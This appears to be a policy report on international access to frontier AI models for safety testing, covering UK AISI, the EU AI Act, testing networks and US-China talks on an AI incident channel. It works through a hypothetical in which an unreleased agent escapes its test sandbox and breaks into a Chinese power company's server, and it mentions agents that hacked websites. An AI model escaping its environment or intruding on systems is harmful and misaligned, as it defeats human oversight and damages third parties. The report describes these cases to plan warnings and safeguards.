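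The October draft of China's technology export catalogue would make some cooperation easier. Automatic licences would be available for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, according to the commerce ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry also promises extra support for technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign testers could keep using Chinese models remotely without an export licence.

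Cyber testing would be harder. The draft would restrict exports of AI techniques for finding software flaws and ban exports of techniques for generating malicious code, and testers use both to find out whether a model is dangerous. A Chinese laboratory could probably tell a British institute whether a model had passed, but it might need a licence to share the tool that produced the result, and might not be able to share some tools at all. If the researcher who built the tool were on the travel list, she could explain it over video but would need official permission to go to London and help run it.

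## What access do other governments have to models built abroad?

A government that wants to examine a frontier model built in another country usually has to ask the developer, and the developer's home government may now object. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing American models before their release under voluntary agreements when, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until American agencies had tested them. It had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October. The European Union can demand access by law, testing institutes in several countries compare their methods, and some researchers want countries without a leading developer to build a model together, but none of these would have given British testers access to the model they missed.

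### What AISI gets from its agreements

The Indian Express reports that AISI has agreements with major developers to receive models before deployment and assess their capabilities and risks. Most of this work needs only remote access. Testers can try to make a model attack a simulated network, or try to get past its safeguards, without holding the weights. Remote access is convenient for both sides, but it also lets a developer end AISI's access whenever it likes.

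AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, the minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach, a health regulator can examine a chatbot that diagnoses patients, but no regulator is responsible for obtaining access to the model behind it.

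The voluntary system worked well for a while. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that AISI published detailed cyber tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network without help. Two days later the government wrote to British business leaders, warning them of the increased risk and advising them how to respond. Few governments could have moved that fast. Farrell partly credits AISI's ability to pay technical specialists double the normal civil service salary, which it can do because the government counts the cost as research and development.

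In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of the very few bodies to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners, which did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which follows a Financial Times story, describes this as the first time Anthropic had released a model without AISI taking part in the pre-release tests.

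In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad, but it did not explain the limit. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for the limit, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani summary of the Financial Times story. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to the same summary.

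OpenAI did give AISI access to its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested the model before its public release that same week. So in early September, British testers could examine one leading American model but not the other.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee. The committee had been asking to meet AISI since July, and on 7 September Byrne complained that the institute had finally offered a date when MPs would be away. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that de Zoete's letter confirmed AISI had tested Astra. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

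### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models related to Astra. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Unnamed sources told Politico that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

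An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this was natural "because they're American companies" and had been policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The security argument makes some sense. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first a head start in repairing or exploiting them. An American agency might reasonably want its own systems patched before the model is shared with anyone else, even an ally.

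The claim about existing policy is harder to believe, because Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview in April, Fable in June and Astra at the start of September, each before release. Perhaps American testers finished with Astra first and then let Britain have it, in which case the policy was about the order of testing, or perhaps the official was describing a new policy as an old one. Nobody has published the policy, so outsiders can't tell which.

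The timing also limited what the request could achieve. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, AISI could presumably open an account like any other customer. But it would have missed the period before launch, when a developer can fix a weakness before attackers find it, and it might not have had access to any version with fewer safeguards.

Politico's report was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week in New York proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI safety worldwide. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appears in Business Standard. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic".

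### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain's AISI early access to new models. The reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to the Telegraph's account in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

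The next day, Narayan publicly confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", without naming the others. Gemini 4 Argon is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

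Much of the story still depends on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a letter to an MP | On the record |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director | On the record |
| Washington asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | British officials, as a suspicion | Unconfirmed |
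| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | Unnamed sources in Washington and an unnamed British official | Likely, since officials on both sides described it |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Fits what the minister said next, but no American official confirmed it publicly |
| AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The AI minister | On the record, without a full list |

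LBC presents the White House request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This may be right, but the request became public more than three weeks after the launch, and no named official has linked it to Anthropic's decision. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model.

### What changed for Britain

To cooperate, a party needs legal permission, access to the system, technical knowledge and the power to make its own side comply. Before September, AISI had most of these. Its agreements with the companies gave it access to their models, and its tests of Mythos showed that it had the technical knowledge to evaluate them. It could promise that its staff would keep a developer's secrets. It could not delay a launch, but British ministers could act on its findings, as they did in April.

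During the dispute, AISI's staff had less to test, though they knew as much as before. American law does not seem to have been the obstacle. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its June order on Anthropic's models, and the reports describe a White House request rather than an order. Anthropic could perhaps have refused, but that would not have been easy. Commerce had reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, and the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

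By mid-October AISI had models to test again, but its access now depended on the White House as well as the companies. AISI's scientists could explain to Anthropic's engineers why early testing was useful, but the engineers were no longer the people who needed convincing, so a minister had to lobby for restored access.

British agencies can get a developer to act only by persuading it. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told Byrne's committee what they would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that the company would investigate at once and could pause the model's training or deployment. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said that his company would withdraw a model if an agency showed it convincing evidence. Both pointed out that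 their companies do not fully control models running on other companies' computers. These promises are useful, but they leave the developer to judge whether the evidence is convincing. They are more useful if AISI sees the model before release, because otherwise it can give a warning only after the public has the model.

Commercial caution, as well as the US government, can keep British officials from getting information they want. In the autumn METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. No government had told Anthropic to keep the passages secret. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked to see the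 report in confidence by 11 December.

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he would open AISI's expertise to other countries, and the latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had also asked developers to be transparent and to work with AISI, and AISI is still asking them to do so. Other countries could learn a lot from AISI's testers, but AISI cannot share its access to a model with them because the developer controls that access.

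### Can the European Union compel access?

On paper, the EU can compel foreign developers to cooperate. Its AI Act puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", defined as risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risks. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

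If the Commission suspected that an American model on sale in Europe was dangerous, it could first demand documents from the developer under Article 91 of the Act. If these did not settle the matter, Article 92 would let it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer would have to provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, and might also have to hand over source code. Under Article 93, the Commission could then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

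AISI has no comparable powers. But the Commission's powers were only a month old when the British dispute began, and none of the accounts cited here describes it using them to carry out a formal evaluation or impose a fine. It is too early to know how forcefully the Commission will use them.

The Act is also weaker before release than after it. Its duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, not to models still in development. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that a model will cross the computing threshold. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to provide a safety report by launch. The Commission may therefore know that a model is coming and read the developer's account of it, but this is much less access than it would have if its own testers could try to break the model a month before launch.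 The Act probably did not apply at all to Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use.

A developer could also respond to an unwelcome demand by not selling the model in Europe. The developer would lose customers, and European companies would lack a product that their competitors had.

American law can also block the Commission's access. Under the June export order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Commission evaluator use Fable. If Washington issued a similar order today, a developer without a licence would have to break American law by giving access or risk a European fine by refusing, and the Commission could not issue the licence itself. In June, seven weeks before its powers began, the Commission could only object that security was a shared concern and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, as Minval Politika reports.

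A right to inspect a model is of little use without inspectors who can find its flaws. Farrell argues that Britain has the experts and the EU has the power, and that each should copy the other. In April the EU's AI Office was hiring technology specialists on one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total, and its post of lead scientific adviser, which opened for applications in late 2024, was still empty. The Act's provision for outside experts might help, and some of those experts could be British.

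### What the testing institutes do together

Government testers also have their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members at the time, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's joint exercises have mostly been about learning how to test models. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to see whether different teams would get the same results from the same model. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to add things that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in how a team set up the test affected the results.

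Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around the safeguards. Humans and an AI system both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied by language. A developer that tests only in English might therefore miss a weakness in another language, and an automated grader might miss it too.

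The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The testers used public tasks and focused on testing methods, because agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent takes many steps, and it can fail a task because it is harmless or because the testers gave it a broken tool.

This work is useful and addresses the problem British and American testers face when their scores differ, but it does not give anyone access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the network has no power to obtain an unreleased one from a developer. Kenya's testers could learn to run a British hacking test, but they would still have to ask OpenAI for access to an unreleased model to run it on.

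In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done, and is a fair description of what the members do. The bigger worry for the network is that its American member, CAISI, no longer publishes its research, which leaves the other members with fewer American results to compare with their own.

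### Could countries without a leading developer build their own model?

A government that helped build a model would not need to ask a foreign company for access to it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of countries build a model together. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is written for "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and some computing power but could not sustain a leading model alone.

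The memo claims that such a partnership could produce frontier models and that its members need one to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. Without it, they can rely on American or Chinese models, whose owners may cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind. The June export order, seven months later, was the kind of cut-off the memo warned about.

Abecassis and colleagues consider three other options and reject them. They reject closed models from abroad because someone else controls access to them. They reject national champions, meaning one favoured company in each country, because these duplicate one another's expensive computers. They reject open-weight models because these are behind the frontier, and because they expect security agencies to stop the release of the most capable ones. Their case against open models is weaker than the rest, because they put the lag at more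 than six months in one part of the memo but write elsewhere that some open models are only three months behind in certain capabilities. A shorter lag makes it harder to justify spending billions to avoid it.

The memo's cost projections, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

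These figures start from estimates for two xAI models and assume that costs keep growing at their historical rates, about 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. They are not annual budgets, because they leave out researchers' pay and a leading developer may do several large runs in a year. They could also be far too low. The memo notes that Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the memo's projection for that year, and that another forecaster expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. It also warns that its method has significant limitations.

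Even on the lower figures, no single bridge power is close. As a minister described it to the Lords in June, Britain's entire programme for its own AI capabilities comes to £1.6 billion, including £1.1 billion for hardware. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China about 231,000, while the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The EU plans five large data centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If all five opened on time and worked on one project, that might be enough to train a competitive model, though the memo says keeping up afterwards would probably take much more money.

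The paper suggests that the partnership could spend less than the Americans by sharing the early stages of training and betting on new methods. It cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less. But both were still behind it, and a partnership that wanted guaranteed access to a slightly weaker model could download one from DeepSeek.

The proposed organisation would have a few central sites, since good researchers want to work with other good researchers. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff and receive rights to the models in return. An appointed leadership would make daily decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The precedents include the European particle physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the international fusion reactor ITER, which is many years late. AI models become outdated so quickly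 that a partnership run like ITER would be useless. Abecassis and colleagues recognise that the organisation would have to move much faster than these precedents.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than the memo suggests. The memo says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include a French scientist who has spent twenty years in California and has no plans to leave. The partnership would have to offer "substantial salaries" and an inspiring purpose, both of which American developers already offer. In a 2026 chapter on whether the AI race will open up to more countries, Chatham House also names capital and talent among the main obstacles for would-be competitors. It is somewhat hopeful that higher defence spending could attract some of both by giving start-ups a reliable customer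 and drawing specialists to the same cities.

The most serious objection, found in the memo's own footnotes, is that the plan assumes members can keep buying advanced chips, which in practice come from American companies. The project is meant to free its members from American decisions, but it would need American permission to begin. The US government might give permission, since the customers are mostly allies, but it could also withdraw it halfway through. Making chips at home would take another enormous investment.

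Abecassis and colleagues reply that the money would not be wasted if the project fell short, because members would still have trained staff, useful datasets and public computers. That is true, but countries could get these by funding research and computing without trying to match OpenAI.

A joint model would give its members' testers a right to examine a system throughout its training and a say in whether to release it, neither of which AISI has ever had from an American company. If the model were strong, the partnership could also offer American testers early access to it and ask for the same in return. Its testers would still most need to see American models, because most people and companies in the member countries would probably keep using them.

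## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to compare how they test models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them. Neither government is known to have defined what counts as an incident or named the people who would send and receive the warnings. Bessent is the only source for the claim that the two presidents want a human involved in every military decision made with AI.

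### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The pledge did not cover software that might be used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

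President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would write a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI (SCMP, 2026). The later accounts cited here do not mention the protocol, although Bessent mentioned "best practices" again in November.

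Each side suspected the other wanted to talk because it was behind. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators were arguing by July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing.

The US and China held the first session of the new dialogue in the United States in September, during trade talks just before Xi's state visit. At those talks, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September, the last day of the visit, and China announced them the next day.

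In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, and China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. In Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. He gave no details of what the joint guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

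### Comparing the two accounts

The September announcements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American wording below from the White House's fact sheet. The Chinese wording comes from the foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

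| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Bessent, on television: a human in any military decision | Xi, as reported by Xinhua: AI always under human control |
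| Further steps (November) | Trump, at a press conference: "joint guardrails" | Greater cooperation on AI |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". On 20 November Trump told reporters that Xi liked his term, but Xinhua had quoted Xi the day before talking about artificial intelligence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The difference in terms probably matters little in practice, but it could matter if lawyers ever had to define an incident. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, which would exclude every system that has caused trouble so far.

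The accounts of human control differ much more. Rediff (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi's reported words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention weapons or armed forces, so a Chinese official could later say truthfully that Xi had been talking about AI in general.

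Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, released a joint declaration that day that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, so the leaders were willing to put a military pledge in writing. The remark about military AI was not written down, perhaps because it came up too late to draft, or perhaps because one side did not want to be held to it. That makes it weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which covered far fewer decisions but which both governments put in writing.

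### Did the November exchange take place?

It isn't clear whether the presidents' conversation kept the September promise. Either government could claim that it did, because Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But after Shenzhen, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. Their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, partly online. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was also looking ahead to the next round.

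None of the accounts cited here reports that officials met on the 27th, and only United Daily News gives that date. The meeting may have taken place quietly, since the first session produced little more than a sentence from a commerce ministry spokesman. If it did, there is no public list of who attended.

### Why trade officials lead the talks

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the September session, according to United Daily News. They also lead the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry describes the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

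The June executive order made Treasury one of the three departments responsible for setting up the review of frontier models, which gives Bessent some claim to discuss rogue software, though a finance minister is still an unusual choice. He Lifeng is senior enough to call on several ministries, which helps because China divides authority over AI among them. The two men meet often, and both can reach their presidents quickly.

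The disadvantage is that the same officials are also in a dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Bessent's department had helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. As far as outsiders know, the AI talks have no separate schedule or staff to keep them going if the truce collapses.

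No frontier developer or testing institute appears in the published accounts of the dialogue, including CAISI, the American testing centre, and its Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has no reported role either. The closest thing to an industry presence was Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was at the Beijing and Washington summits. Engineers may well advise the delegations in private, but nobody has said so.

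### What would they exchange about testing?

Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expects the US and China to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. It is unclear how much this would involve.

One easy form of cooperation would be for American officials to advise their Chinese counterparts to test a model with its safety filters off and to give it several attempts at each task. Many testers already know this, so sharing it would reveal no secrets. Either CAISI or Shanghai AI Laboratory could provide such advice.

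Comparing what each country tests for and what result would worry it would be more useful. If American testers checked whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious and Chinese testers did not, learning this would give the Chinese testers a reason to start. But the National Security Agency keeps the American threshold for hacking ability secret, and the developers hold the detailed results for their own models. China's internet regulator holds the results of its security assessments, but these deal largely with what chatbots say.

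The exercises would be even harder to share, because they could help attackers and because China's draft export list would restrict some of the tools. Neither country is likely to let the other examine an unreleased model, since even British testers could not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

Another difference between the two countries complicates the May plan to keep models away from criminals: many leading Chinese models have open weights. OpenAI or Anthropic could describe to Alibaba how an account behaves when its owner is planning a ransomware attack, and Alibaba could look for the same pattern among its own remote users. But this would not help with copies that criminals run themselves.

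Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be awkward for Bessent because American developers submit to federal reviews voluntarily. He could describe what OpenAI and Google currently do, but he could not promise that they would continue. China already requires an assessment, but designed it mostly for other risks.

### What counts as human judgment?

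Bessent's other subject was keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. For civilian systems, this might mean comparing rules on when an agent must stop and ask a person for permission. Developers have most of the relevant knowledge because they see where their agents go wrong.

The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) control military systems and the rules for using them, but neither is reported to be part of the dialogue. For the Shenzhen understanding to work, they would have to agree on which decisions it covers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what a "major" military action is, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check.

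A warship's software might identify an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommend firing, with eight seconds for the officer on duty to respond. If the officer presses "confirm", the ship has complied with one reading of Bessent's words, because a human was involved. But if the officer had no time to look at the evidence, the software effectively made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

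Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a small drone's choice of which truck to follow, while "major military actions" probably would not. A navy that wanted to use autonomous drones would prefer the second phrase.

The Pentagon's refusal to let Anthropic limit autonomous weapons is consistent with what Bessent described, because the Pentagon said it objected to a company having the final say, and that objection does not apply to Trump. But the refusal suggests that American officials would resist a precise rule that someone else could enforce against them.

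An exchange could still start modestly. Without revealing any targets, each side might describe how a machine's recommendation reaches a person and what that person can see before approving it. Military officers would have to explain this, since Treasury staff would not know.

### What counts as an incident?

The two sides seem to have different events in mind. The American proposal in September covered incidents that threaten national security. A few weeks later, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators on the negotiators' aims for November. The negotiators wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour mean that a model is seriously out of control. They also wanted to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed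 to report.

These lists only partly overlap. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into a small hosting company would be out of control, but might not threaten any country's national security. If thieves copied the weights of an American frontier model, the US government would certainly call that a national security threat, even though the model would have done nothing unusual. American officials would also probably suspect China first, so they would be unlikely to call the Chinese government about it.

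The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a market crash caused by AI. During a crash, officials at stock exchanges and central banks would have the most useful information, so a channel run by the Treasury might suit this kind of incident better than most others.

### From a company's alarm to a warning in Beijing

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an unreleased agent on hacking exercises. At two in the morning, the agent gets out of its test environment and into a server belonging to a power company in Guangdong, in southern China, and the developer's engineers notice at six. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a procedure for this, so the later steps in this table are inferred from what each party holds.

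| Step | Who would act | Whose approval they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent and save its records | The developer's security staff | Their own managers' |
| Tell the US government | The developer's executives and lawyers | The company's own, since federal officials are still considering whether to require such reports |
| Confirm what happened and how serious it is | Probably CISA, the cybersecurity agency, or the NSA, with the developer's engineers | The agency's, and a classification officer's for any secret details |
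| Decide to warn China | Treasury, with the White House and other departments | Probably a senior White House official's |
| Send the warning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pass it to someone who can protect the server | A Chinese contact, then one or more ministries, then the power company | Probably a senior official's, because a foreign government is involved |
| Ask the developer a technical question | Chinese engineers, back through both governments | Both governments', and the developer's |

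The second step could easily take the longest. The company's lawyers would be telling the authorities that its software had broken into a foreign power company, which might be a crime and would alarm investors. Officials would then have their own reasons to hesitate, because Beijing would learn from the warning that an unreleased American model could break into Chinese infrastructure.

Meanwhile, engineers in Guangdong would see an intrusion from American computers and would not know it was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this concern in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, quoted in The Straits Times, after OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. He wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack.

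A phone call would not be enough, since a government that was attacking deliberately could also call and claim it was an accident. The caller would be more convincing if the message included the addresses of the machines involved and the passwords the agent had stolen, because Chinese engineers could then block the intrusion at once, which a real attacker would not want. The developer has this information, so its engineers would need permission to share it quickly, possibly before anyone understood the whole incident.

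Governments could shorten the chain of approvals by agreeing on a first message that a duty officer may send without asking anyone. The officer could say that the intrusion came from their side, that it was unintended, and how to block it. A fuller explanation could go through the slower approvals afterwards.

If the agent had escaped from a Chinese developer instead, Chinese officials could more easily compel the company to talk than US officials could compel an American one. They might still have to consult several bodies before telling the US anything. Neither country's arrangement would help much if somebody in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American hospital. The developer would not see how the model was being used, and Chinese officials might reasonably say they had no incident to report.

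### Do the talks make anything safer?

The best argument for the talks is that they require little of either country and might help contain a kind of accident that has already happened. AI agents have broken into computers that their developers never meant them to touch. In a crisis, it would help Bessent to know which Chinese official to call and to have met him many times. The two countries don't need to trust each other very much to hold the talks, since both want to avoid fighting over an accident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such discussions. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely, but the two countries could set up a warning system without one.

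Sceptics can point out that the governments have made similar promises for most of 2026: a dialogue in May, a dialogue and a channel in September, and guardrails in November. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. KJZZ judged that Trump's Asian trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

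Their larger aims also conflict. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese agenda, as Yuyuan Tantian describes it, includes giving more countries a voice. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent would probably agree. In his November speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

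The sceptics are right about the record so far, but their argument is weaker against the warning channel than against the rest. Officials could discuss human judgment for years without changing what any soldier or engineer does. The two governments could test a warning channel with a drill to see whether someone answers at any hour, without revealing secrets or resolving their argument about chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on a telephone number and one example of an incident would be a modest result for a fourth summit in a year, but more than either government has announced so far.

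## What can companies and scientists still arrange across borders?

Scientists and companies don't need government approval to write a joint research agenda, publish a testing method, warn each other about an attacker, or test a model they already have access to. But they can't make promises on behalf of a state, and American competition law may forbid rival developers from agreeing to slow down. In 2026, the head of Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for ways to slow development and addressed most of their requests to governments.

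### What the scientists have produced

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings of senior Chinese and Western researchers. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group first met in Britain in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

The participants agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to support research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that a powerful model is safe before deploying it. These statements don't bind companies, but they gave scientists from both countries a written position on self-improving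 AI about two years before Bessent and his Chinese counterparts began discussing guardrails.

The first Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers in April 2025. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. It also suggests that rivals can share safety work that gives neither an advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. The 2026 edition, which includes principles for AI agents, followed from the 2025 meeting.

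Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and they nominate its advisory panel, but independent scientists decide what goes in. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for countries that disagree about policy to take part.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

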